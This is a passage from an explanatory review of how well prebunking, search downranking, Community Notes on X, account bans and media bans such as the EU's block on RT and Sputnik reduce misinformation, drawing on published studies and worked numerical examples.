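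The data that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed suggest that repeated testing matters. In one experiment, people who had played *Bad News* rated headlines again after 1, 5 and 13 weeks, and at 13 weeks they were still stricter than before playing. In another, people were tested just after the game and not again until nine weeks later, when the effect had gone. Answering questions about misinformation every few weeks may have reminded the first group of the lesson. The lasting effect in that group was scepticism, since neither experiment found better discernment at any point.

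Forgetting seems to be the main reason for the decline. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), citing Maertens and colleagues (2025), notes that inoculation can lose its effect as people forget it and encounter propaganda again. Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped restore the effect, much as reminders help with rebuttals.

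The need for boosters makes prebunking less convenient. One advertisement costs five cents per view, but a platform that wanted lasting protection would have to keep buying advertisements, and people who see the same lesson every month may start to skip it.

### Content that nobody has detected

Prebunking is a weak response if moderators already know about a post. Suppose 30% of readers would believe a false post, and inoculation shifts their judgement by the adjusted figure of 0.14 standard deviations. About 25% of inoculated readers would still believe it, a reduction of roughly 16%. Removing the post before 84% of its views had occurred would protect more people than prebunking, even if every reader had watched the video. With the unadjusted figure of 0.36, removal would have to come before about 63% of the views.

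But prebunking also works on posts that moderators miss and so can't label or remove. For instance, suppose moderators instantly removed 20 out of every 100 equally popular false posts. A video that had reached half of the readers and cut their belief by 16% would prevent about 8% of the harm from the other 80. This is much less than the removals would prevent, but it would add to their effect. Prebunking also reaches private messages and conversations, where there may be no moderator.

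Prebunking requires knowing what to prepare people for, which is easiest when the same claims keep coming back. Accusations of fraud follow many elections, for example, so officials can explain in advance how they count and check votes. Carey and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prebunking in the United States and Brazil and found that it increased confidence in elections, as did corrections from credible sources.

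Teaching techniques reduces guessing but doesn't remove it. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, found that *Bad News* made players more resistant to real viral misinformation that used techniques from the game. Such lessons are less certain to help with other techniques. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which inoculation also protected people against arguments it hadn't mentioned, but prebunking often fails to carry over between types of misinformation.

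The five videos would do little to help a reader judge the claim "Three nurses at Millbrook Hospital have died from this year's flu vaccine". It isn't especially emotional, doesn't contradict itself or offer a false choice, and attacks nobody. The reader would need a different lesson, on asking how anyone established the cause of death, and someone would have to anticipate that need and teach the lesson before the post appeared.

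## Labels, ranking and Community Notes on live platforms

People in experiments have to look at a label or rebuttal, but on a live platform they can ignore it. A trial on the search engine DuckDuckGo is especially useful because it tested both information and downranking on ordinary users searching for news about the Russian invasion of Ukraine. It covered over 463,000 pages of search results in ten countries and six languages, and every page included a link to a Russian state-affiliated outlet with a record of publishing false information.

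DuckDuckGo randomly left some pages as they were and changed others. On some, it moved the Russian outlets down the page. On others, it added a row of related news stories at the top, or a panel with a message from Wikipedia and a link to read more. Two of the messages were a form of prebunking, since they contradicted the Russian claim that there had been no invasion. A third warned of heavy censorship in Russian reporting on Ukraine.

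On unchanged pages, users clicked on a Russian outlet 5.84% of the time. Strong downranking cut this to 2.90%, and weaker downranking cut it by nearly 30%. None of the panels had a significant effect on these clicks, and users followed the panels' own links at most 0.27% of the time. The row of news stories didn't significantly reduce clicks on the Russian outlets either, but it increased clicks on news by 40%, so people do respond to information on a results page when they are looking for it.

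The trial is good evidence that downranking reduces exposure far more than a general notice does. But it measured clicks, not belief, so it couldn't detect whether people who read the panel and then opened a Russian site trusted that site less. The panels were also about the war in general and appeared apart from the Russian links, so users had to connect the two themselves. A warning on the link itself might have had more effect.

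Downranking also works on people who read nothing. Each place further down the page cut the odds of a click by 26% for the Russian outlets and by 21% for other news, so downranking would hide an honest site almost as well if it were wrongly classified. DuckDuckGo announced its policy on its help pages before the trial, but few users are likely to have read them.

A trial by Aslett and colleagues (2022) did measure belief. They asked Americans to install a browser extension that shows news sites' reliability ratings from the company NewsGuard next to links in search results and social feeds. On average, the ratings didn't detectably improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their belief in popular false claims. There was only suggestive evidence of improvement among the people who read the most misinformation.

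NewsGuard rates whole sites, so readers can't learn from its ratings what is wrong with a particular story. Community Notes, the system on X, adds explanations to individual posts.

### How Community Notes works

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and users worldwide have seen its notes since December 2022. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Anyone with a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and a clean record can apply to be a contributor. New contributors begin by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can write their own once their ratings have matched the system's final decisions often enough.

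A note is a short text that corrects a post or adds missing context, usually with a link to a source. At first only contributors can see it. If enough of them find it helpful, X shows it to everyone directly under the post. Readers therefore see the rebuttal at the same time as the claim, as they would a label.

The difficult part is deciding which notes to show. In the early pilot, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", according to *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues). A rule like this lets any large group push through notes that only its own side likes. The team replaced it with one based on agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. The system infers contributors' viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, rather than asking about their politics.

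Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. μ is how generous raters are in general, and i_u is how much more generous this rater is than others. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

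Suppose two contributors write notes on the post about the Millbrook nurses. Note A says, with links, that no staff member has died this year and that the photograph shows a funeral in another country. Note B says, "More lies from anti-vaccine extremists. Vaccines are safe." Each note gets 100 ratings from two groups of raters who usually disagree, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. For simplicity, let μ be 0.3 and all raters be equally generous.

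| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the first group | 45 of 50 | 90 of 90 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the second group | 35 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 80% | 92% |
| Helpfulness (i_n) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Slant (f_n) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Under the old 84% rule | Hidden | Shown |
| Under the current rule | Shown | Hidden |

For Note A, the formula has to produce 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, so i_n is 0.5 and f_n is 0.1. For Note B, it has to produce 1.0 and 0.2, so i_n is only 0.3. Note B gets more "helpful" ratings, but mostly because more of its raters came from the group that likes it. The real algorithm works on the same principle, but it estimates everyone's values at once from millions of ratings and has extra safeguards.

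The rule selects notes that people agree on, which aren't necessarily true. Baxter, an engineer on the project, says that people who usually disagree tend to agree only on notes that are very accurate. For example, they may accept that a video of a bombing is two years old. But if they can't agree on any note, readers see none, even if one is correct.

Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, doubts that a correct note is worth showing if many readers would find it unfair, because it may inform nobody and reduce trust in the system. He may be right about committed partisans, but warning labels reduce belief in false headlines even among people who completely distrust fact-checkers. Some of the notes withheld for this reason would therefore probably have helped readers who disliked them.

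### What happens after a note appears

In an early test, Twitter showed notes to some users and hid them from a control group. Users who could see the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts they were attached to. This test measures individual decisions well, but it can't measure total spread, because one user's decision not to repost something affects what her followers in both groups see.

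Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated how notes affect a post's total spread. They tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 that had a proposed note, of which 6,757 eventually displayed one. They compared each noted post with a combination of several posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to closely match the noted post's history until its note appeared. The difference between the noted post and this combination over the next 48 hours is the estimated effect of the note.

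| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life | Implied share still to come when the note appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 32% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 41% |

The first column shows how well notes work on people who can see them. The second is much lower because it includes everything that happened before the note appeared. The last column is the second divided by the first, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note went up.

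Notes also reduced reposts far more than views. X shows posts to an author's followers and recommends them to other users, so a post can reach many people without anyone reposting it. Notes were especially effective at shortening long chains of reposts, in which people repost what others have reposted. Rumours often spread through these chains, but the chains seem to account for only part of a typical post's audience.

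Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found an even larger effect after notes were displayed. Using data on 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, they compared posts that got a visible note with similar posts that didn't. Notes reduced reposts by an average of 62.0% over roughly the next 12 hours. The reduction grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

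The two estimates differ partly because of timing. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by about 25% in the first two months after the public launch, but by about 70% after 21 months. An estimate of 46.1% from spring 2023 fits this trend fairly well. The methods also differ. Slaughter and colleagues object that the method behind the larger estimate depends on the strong assumption that both sets of posts would have followed parallel trends without notes. Chuai and colleagues found parallel trends in the hours before notes appeared, which makes the assumption more plausible.

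Other research seems to contradict both results. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that misleading tweets with visible notes didn't get less engagement than those without. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes it as curious that some of the same researchers reported both a reduction of about 60% and no reduction. But the first figure covers only the hours after a note appears, while the second result compares total engagement. A large effect on the last quarter of a post's reposts is easy to miss in the total, particularly because popular posts are more likely to get notes.

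A note sometimes leads an author to delete the post. Chuai and colleagues found that authors deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes, compared with 9.8% of posts without them. After they adjusted for other differences, a visible note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. This kind of takedown is unusual because the author makes the decision after seeing the reasons. But people who read the post before it was deleted may never see the note.

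### Notes and belief

None of these studies of live posts measured belief. The best evidence on belief is a survey experiment that Wojcik and colleagues ran on representative samples of Twitter users. They randomly assigned people to see a potentially misleading tweet with or without a note, then asked them whether they agreed with statements summarising the tweet's claims. Notes selected by the algorithm reduced agreement with misleading claims about as much as journalists' fact-checks had in recent large studies.

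They also found that asking people how accurate a tweet was, as most experiments on labels do, missed much of this effect, possibly because a post can contain several claims. Someone who reads the note on a true headline about a nurse who died after a flu vaccination could still rate the headline as accurate but no longer believe that the vaccine killed her. Accuracy ratings may therefore make an effective note look useless when the content is misleading but not false.

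Notes seem to correct some kinds of claims better than others. In an experiment by Kankham and Hou (2024), people who saw either notes or links to related news articles were less likely to believe rumours than a control group. Notes worked better than articles on rumours that people hoped were true, but worse on rumours that they feared were true. The Millbrook claim is one that people fear is true, so a short note may not be the best response to it.

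These results are consistent with other evidence on rebuttals. Notes give reasons, and people trust them slightly more than flags without explanations. But Twitter employees ran the main experiment, and its participants faced fewer distractions than users scrolling through a feed. It also lacked a group that never saw the content, which would have approximated removal.

### Notes that come late

Requiring opponents to agree delays notes, because each note must wait until enough people from both sides have rated it. Renault and colleagues (2024), as cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, found that notes took an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours, with a few very late notes raising the mean to 61.4 hours. In their data, posts that eventually got a note received half of their first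 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours.

Late notes are also less effective on the readers they reach. Notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68.0%, but those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours reduced them by 46.1%. Perhaps the people still sharing a post a day later are the ones who care most about it.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for raters to agree, since other users often object to a post almost immediately. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study of over 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts received a debunking reply within two hours, while notes took an average of 24.29 hours. But replies are easy to overlook, and nobody has checked whether they are right.

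The view figures allow a rough estimate of how much belief a note prevents compared with removal. Suppose a post would have got 1,000 views, with 410 still to come when the note appeared. As in the earlier timing example, assume that 30% of readers would believe the post and that the note cuts belief by 27.6%. The note also cuts the remaining views by 13.5%, to about 355.

| | Believers |
|---|---|
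| No response | 300 |
| Note | 254 |
| Removal at the same moment | 177 |

The note prevents 15% of the false beliefs and removal prevents 41%. Neither helps the first 590 readers. About two-thirds of the note's benefit comes from informing people who still see the post, which a study that counted only views would miss. The rest comes from reducing the post's audience. The 27.6% figure comes from experiments on other kinds of warning, so a clear note with a good source might do better, and one that people scroll past would do worse.

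### Posts that never get a note

Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. Estimates vary with the period and the sample, but others are similar. Combined with the 11.6% reduction in reposts described above, this suggests that notes prevent only about 1% of all reposts of posts that someone has tried to correct (9% × 11.6%). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because posts that get notes are more popular than posts that don't.

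Baxter thinks it's good that X doesn't show every proposed note, since many are inaccurate, badly written or unnecessary. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. Accurate notes seem to go unshown most often on polarising subjects such as national elections, where raters are least likely to agree.

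Notes can fail because a claim is hard to fact-check, as well as because people disagree, as Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) found in *The Laziness of the Crowd*. They studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that contributors had flagged as misleading between January 2024 and June 2025, and asked 382 people how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check. Posts that the participants judged easiest to check had a 9.3% chance of getting a visible note, compared with 5.0% for the hardest.

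Contributors wrote as many notes on the hard posts as on the easy ones, but fewer people rated those notes. The best note on one of the hardest posts got nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on one of the easiest. There was no significant rise in "not helpful" ratings, which would have suggested disagreement. Many raters seem to look at a complicated claim and move on without rating the notes.

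The claims that were hard to check also tended to be more believable. Only 4.6% of the posts that were both plausible and hard to check got a visible note, compared with 10.5% of the posts that were easiest to check. Wack and colleagues had an AI system check all the posts, and it didn't judge the hard ones more likely to be true, so they ruled out greater accuracy as the reason for the gap. The evidence is only a correlation, and people often disagreed about how hard the same post was to check. Wack and colleagues argue that this disagreement would make the pattern look weaker than it is.

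Wack and colleagues cite an experiment by Jalbert and Wack (2026) in which removing plausible false content was uniquely effective at reducing belief in conspiracy theories. Ordinary people, however, preferred to moderate implausible content. If raters on X have the same preference, notes will mostly appear on posts that few readers would have believed.

### Content that is misleading but not false

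In principle, notes suit misleading content well. A contributor can respond to the headline "Nurse, 34, dies two days after flu jab" by adding that she died in a car crash, without calling the headline false. The potential benefit is large, since Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that unflagged misleading posts on Facebook discouraged vaccination far more in total than flagged posts did.

They did so mainly by reaching more people, so a system that aimed to reduce total harm would start with widely seen posts, even if they were only slightly misleading. Contributors don't choose posts quite this way. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) compared posts that contributors had written notes on with posts for which ordinary users had requested notes, an option X introduced in 2024. The posts with requests averaged 4.8 million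 views, while the posts with notes averaged 2.2 million.

Requests for Community Notes help a little. If a post gets enough requests, X alerts the contributors with the best records, and Pilarski and Pröllochs found that these alerts made them write notes sooner. But requests seem to have prompted notes on only about 12% of the posts that qualified for an alert, as Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Request a Note*. Raters found the requested notes more helpful and less polarised than other notes, partly because the writers chose posts that were more clearly misleading.

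Notes probably don't reach many subtly misleading posts. It is often hard to judge whether a true story gives a false impression, and raters tend to avoid hard judgements. People on opposite sides of an argument may also disagree about which missing facts matter, even if they accept the same facts. No study has yet measured how much notes reduce the harm from unflagged content.

### Biased and coordinated raters

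When a system shows notes that opponents agree on, anyone who wants to hide a note can refuse to agree. X publishes the Community Notes code, so Truong and colleagues could run the algorithm on artificial ratings. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and checked whether the algorithm published the helpful ones.

Under these conditions, the algorithm failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes even when every rater was honest. The figure rose above 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful.

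One cause seems to be a shortage of ratings. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The two tests also differed in other ways, but a method for separating helpfulness from bias plausibly needs many ratings to work well. On X, most raters see only a tiny fraction of the notes.

Truong and colleagues then added dishonest raters, who behaved normally except that they marked down notes they thought were helpful. X filters out people whose ratings keep contradicting the final outcome, and at first this filter caught most of them. But once about 12% of raters consistently behaved this way, they could change the outcomes, so the filter stopped catching them and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. A coordinated group making up between 5% and 20% of all raters could suppress notes with a particular slant.

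These are simulations, and there is no proof that anyone has done this on X. Recruiting 12% of raters would be hard, since about 1.3 million people have rated at least one note. But a campaign might not need that many accounts if they were very active. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that 20% of raters give about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are the most politically polarised.

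The researchers reran X's algorithm on the real ratings without the ten most active raters. About 3% of the notes that would otherwise have been visible disappeared (4,587 of 152,565). This shows how much influence a few accounts can have over what everyone else reads. It doesn't show that those ten raters were acting in bad faith. Leaving out prolific honest raters would also make a difference, because many notes only just have enough support.

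Unlike Community Notes, removal by a platform doesn't need agreement between opposing sides, so the company can act quickly, but a mistaken or biased decision also takes effect at once. When manipulators defeat Community Notes, a misleading post usually stays up without a note, and other users can still object in the replies. A bad note under an honest post is more dangerous, because readers know that people from both sides are supposed to have approved the note.

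### Replies and later posts

A note also changes how people talk about a post. According to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, replies contained 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage once a note was visible, especially on political posts. A count of angry words doesn't show what people are angry about. If they are angry with the post's author for misleading them, the note has probably worked, but if they are angry about the note, it may have hardened their views.

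Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tested whether public criticism makes users more careful and found no detectable drop in their misleading posts after being corrected. Their preprint, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, covers 19,854 accounts and nearly 12 million posts. They compared each user's posts in the four weeks before and after a note appeared with those of similar users whose posts had notes proposed but never shown. The preprint was first released in August 2026 and hasn't been peer reviewed.

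On average, accounts posted about as much after their first visible note as before (an estimated change of −0.1%, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to +2.6%), which rules out a large deterrent effect. The number of misleading posts, as judged by an AI model, didn't change significantly either. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material increased their posting by 10.2%, and there was weaker evidence that they also produced 8.3% more misleading posts.

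This increase would offset some of the notes' benefit, though how much is unclear. The reduction of nearly half in later reposts applies only to posts that get a note, and most misleading posts don't get one. A ban would stop the account from posting, though its owner could open another.

### Other platforms and AI note writers

Similar systems have spread beyond X. In January 2025, Meta announced that notes would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it now runs them on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As of late 2026, YouTube and TikTok are testing their own versions. All three companies say they base their systems on X's algorithm, but none publishes its code or data, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can therefore repeat most of the studies above only on X.

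The limited public information suggests that these systems have similar coverage problems. Meta reported about 15,000 notes from 70,000 contributors in the first months after its notes program launched in March 2025, and published only about 6% of them. At that rate, notes are a poor replacement for professional fact-checkers if they are meant to cover the same posts. Notes also partly depend on those fact-checkers, since about one in twenty notes on X cites a fact-checking source, and the proportion is higher on sensitive topics.

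AI might speed up Community Notes. An AI system can write a note within seconds of a post appearing, and it can keep working on complicated claims that human contributors might abandon. By late 2025, X was accepting notes from AI note writers that its users had built. Researchers have also developed "Supernotes", in which a language model combines several contributors' notes on the same post into one that people with different views are more likely to accept.

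But in the vaccine data, contributors had written plenty of notes on difficult posts and too few people rated them, so a shortage of notes isn't the main reason that so few appear. AI writers could even make the shortage of raters worse by giving the same people more notes to read. They would help most if their notes were clear and well sourced enough for raters to judge quickly.

Having AI systems rate notes as well would remove the bottleneck, but it would also remove readers' reason to trust the notes, which is that people who usually disagree have approved them. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues also warn that a language model's fact-check can reduce belief in a true claim if it wrongly labels the claim false, and can increase belief in a false claim if it is uncertain. Human raters may catch such mistakes, but only if they take the time to check.

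## Takedowns, account bans and media bans

A single decision can remove thousands of accounts or ban a whole television network, whereas most misleading posts never get a Community Note. Researchers have studied several such decisions, mostly by counting what people posted afterwards.

### Twitter's bans after 6 January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, tracked a panel of more than 500,000 active users. After the suspensions, both the banned accounts and the people who had followed them spread less misinformation. The followers evidently didn't fully replace the lost material with similar posts from other accounts.

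McCabe and colleagues say that they cannot measure how much the bans alone achieved, because everyone on Twitter experienced the attack and the bans within the same few days. The attack itself may have made some people more careful about repeating claims of election fraud. Many users who had spread misinformation but hadn't been banned also left Twitter afterwards. Their departure reduced misinformation there, but they may have continued to spread it elsewhere.

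### The European ban on RT and Sputnik

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned two Kremlin-backed news outlets, Russia Today (RT) and Sputnik. The ban covered television, radio, internet providers and social media. People in Switzerland and the United Kingdom could still see both outlets on Twitter, so researchers had a comparison group.

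Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, collected 677,780 tweets about the war from 146,633 users in those two countries and five EU members. A language model classified each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. About 6% of the users were "connected" to the banned outlets, meaning they had interacted with the outlets or with someone who had.

The ban reduced connected EU users' pro-Russian output by 21.7%, according to the main estimate. This estimate compares the change in their pro-Russian posts after the ban with the change among unconnected EU users, then compares that difference with the same difference outside the EU. Anything that affected everyone in the EU, such as the arrival of refugees, should cancel out, as should anything that affected connected users everywhere.

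The other estimates in the table simply compare EU users with non-EU users.

| Among EU users | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Pro-Russian posts, all users | −13.6% |
| All posts about the war | −6.7% |
| Posts citing RT or Sputnik directly | about −68% |
| Pro-Russian posts that didn't cite them | −13.1% |
| Pro-Russian posts by other regular suppliers | −14.5% |
| Share of posts on the outlets' five main topics that day | −17% |

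The "regular suppliers", users who had posted pro-Russian content on at least four of the eight days before the ban, did not fill the gap, though they were the most obvious candidates. They posted less too, and their tweets got no more engagement than before. Caesmann and colleagues think this is because RT and Sputnik had set the agenda. The outlets gave other people ready-made stories and showed them the Kremlin's line, so pro-Russian posts took more effort to write without them. The drop in posts on the outlets' chosen topics fits this explanation. Some users may also have censored themselves because they expected stricter moderation.

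The simple comparison is less reliable than the main one because the war changed opinion in the EU independently of the ban. But the fall was about 22% among users closest to the outlets and only about 8% among distant ones, and a general change in European opinion wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

Both kinds of estimate are relative, so they can overstate the fall in the EU itself. Suppose connected users cut their pro-Russian posts by 10% in the EU and increased them by 15% elsewhere, while nobody else changed. The estimate would be a relative fall of 21.7% (0.90 / 1.15 = 0.783), although less than half of it would have happened in the EU. These numbers are invented, but mentions of RT and Sputnik did rise by about a third outside the EU, and Caesmann and colleagues accept that the outlets may have shifted their efforts there. The estimates could also be too low, since some EU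 users may have got round the ban.

Part of the 13.6% drop also reflects people posting less about the war overall. The pro-Russian share of their posts fell by only about 7%, if the two estimates in the table are comparable. The results cover just two weeks on one platform. The comparison ended when the United Kingdom banned the outlets on 18 March, and Twitter later withdrew the free data access that researchers had relied on.

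*Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) covers a longer period and people more likely to find propaganda appealing. The study tracked 492 public Facebook groups in nine EU countries that regularly shared links to fringe media, mostly far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy sites. In the three months after the ban, links to RT and Sputnik collapsed, and links to other pro-Russian outlets remained rare.

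Some of the propaganda seems to have reached these groups another way, through Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. The groups often linked to Telegram, and the number of pro-Russian channels among the 50 they linked to most rose from 7 to 14. In the German groups, members shared the leading pro-Russian channels less than leading channels overall, at an average of 187 times each compared with 243. The paper's abstract and results are inconsistent about whether links to alternative platforms increased overall.

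This study has no comparison group outside the EU. Russia invaded Ukraine less than a week before the ban, so interest in the war might have doubled the number of popular pro-Russian channels anyway. The collapse in links to RT and Sputnik is much harder to explain without the ban.

### Ukraine's block on VKontakte

In 2017 Ukraine blocked several Russian websites, including VKontakte, one of the most popular social networks in the country. Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, used the abrupt block as a natural experiment to estimate its effect on users' activity. Activity on VKontakte fell, even though the vast majority of users could legally and technically get around the block. Users with strong political and social ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as those with weak ties.

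Golovchenko concludes that ease of access mattered more than politics. Kaiser and colleagues suspected much the same about interstitials. A block can work even if it is possible to evade, as long as most people won't bother.

Activity on a social network includes holiday photographs and messages to relatives, so a fall in activity doesn't show how much less propaganda people saw, or whether they found it somewhere else. Blocking the whole network also cut people off from a lot of harmless content, a problem that a ban on two news outlets mostly avoids.

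Pan and Roberts (2020), cited by Santos Okholm and colleagues, found that China's censorship of Wikipedia affected regular readers least, because they went straight to the pages they wanted. It most affected people who would have come across those pages by chance. Where this pattern holds, removal mainly protects casual readers.

### Vaccine misinformation on Facebook and Twitter

Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation had less encouraging results. Broniatowski and others (2023) found that overall engagement with antivaccine content did not fall. Facebook deleted posts and banned accounts at roughly the same time, so the study could not separate the effects of the two measures.

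Twitter began removing false claims about vaccines in late December 2020, and in March 2021 it adopted a "five strikes" policy, with growing penalties for repeat offenders and eventually a ban. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets from 6.7 million accounts. They sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom, forecast each community's behaviour from earlier data, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

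After removals began, the odds that a tweet came from the community of the most prominent American vaccine sceptics were 67% lower than forecast. Under the later five-strikes policy, the odds were 22% lower, but the community's tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than forecast, and the websites they linked to became less reliable.

Other sceptical communities grew. Sceptics as a whole produced about 25% of the tweets in the sample before the policies and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their retweets rose from roughly one per 500 followers to one per 200. Broniatowski and colleagues blame Twitter's design, which lets anyone retweet anyone else, so people easily find a new route to content when one account disappears. On their theory, removal should work better on Facebook, whose structure is more hierarchical, though it didn't work especially well there either.

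These results show that removal didn't stop vaccine scepticism from growing on Twitter, but scepticism might have grown faster without it. The forecasts are a poor estimate of what would have happened without removal, because they rely on data from before most people could get a COVID-19 vaccine. The sceptics' share of tweets could also have risen because supporters of vaccination lost interest in arguing about it.

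Retweets per follower is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when an account loses followers even if its retweets don't change. An account with 10,000 followers and 20 retweets has one retweet per 500 followers. If it lost 6,000 followers and kept its 20 retweets, it would have one per 200. Few accounts can have lost that many, but mass bans remove followers as well as leaders, so lost followers could explain part of the increase.

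After the January 2021 bans, Broniatowski and colleagues found that the targeted communities were less active but got more retweets per follower and shared lower-quality links. The rise in retweets doesn't necessarily contradict McCabe and colleagues, because lower activity can outweigh it. For example, if a group posts half as much and each post gets 40% more retweets, total retweets still fall by 30%.

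### Evasion and migration

After a ban, people may follow the content to other platforms. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied this with two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels. Santos Okholm and colleagues cite their work among several studies in which popular figures and their audiences moved to alternative platforms after moderation. When audiences move, the drop in misinformation on the original platform overstates what the ban achieved, and the people who move may see more extreme content than before.

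Ordinary users seem less likely to move to other platforms. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) counted how many people in its sample shared links to Gab, BitChute or Parler, three sites with little moderation. Only 16 accounts did so before Twitter's mass bans and 23 afterwards, and only two shared such links more than ten times. But people could have visited these sites without linking to them, and anyone who had left Twitter wouldn't appear in the later count.

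A ban on a community raises a similar problem for researchers, because they can no longer measure members' activity there. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by collecting members' posts from elsewhere. Its dataset covers 25 moderation actions on Reddit, including the 2020 ban on r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing community. In the three months before the ban, regular members posted about 866,000 messages in the community and 1.27 million elsewhere on Reddit. In the three months after it, they posted 1.28 million elsewhere on Reddit. At first sight, they hardly replaced their posts in the banned community with posts elsewhere on the site.

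However, the dataset includes only people who had posted at least ten messages in a community during the earlier period, and people chosen because they posted often tend to post less later. Messages from members chosen in the same way fell by 37% in r/Ask_Reddit, where moderators removed individual posts but the community stayed open, and by 52% in r/science. The banned community's members might therefore have posted less elsewhere without the ban, so they may have replaced some of their lost posts even though the total stayed flat.

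The same decline makes it hard to judge a milder measure, in which Reddit puts a community behind a click-through warning. After the warnings, messages fell by 21% in r/The_Donald, 31% in r/ChapoTrapHouse and 65% in r/Braincels. Only the fall in r/Braincels was larger than those in r/Ask_Reddit and r/science, where Reddit imposed no warning.

A sudden block can also lead people to learn how to evade it. In *How sudden censorship can increase access to information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) argue that abruptly losing something they are used to gives people a reason to learn how to get round the censor, and that they can then also reach material blocked long before. Two days after the EU's ban, RT tried to encourage evasion by publishing instructions for reaching its website.

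The number of people who evade a ban probably depends on how hard evasion is and how much they miss the blocked content. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location from most websites, but Twitter also used signals such as nearby mobile phone masts to locate users, so a simple VPN wasn't enough to see RT there. In Ukraine, activity on VKontakte fell even though most users could have got round the block. People who lose one propaganda outlet, or who have another social network to use, may have little reason to learn how to evade a ban.

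### Takedowns that come late

Takedowns can also fail because they come too late. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 records to estimate how long illegal content stayed online before five platforms removed it.

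They assumed that an item has the same chance of removal every day, however long it has been up. The share of items still online after t days is then

e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average number of days that an item stays up. The last column of the table applies this formula to their estimates of τ.

| Platform | Average time online (τ) | Share still online after a week |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | 31% |
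| Facebook | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 286 days | 98% |

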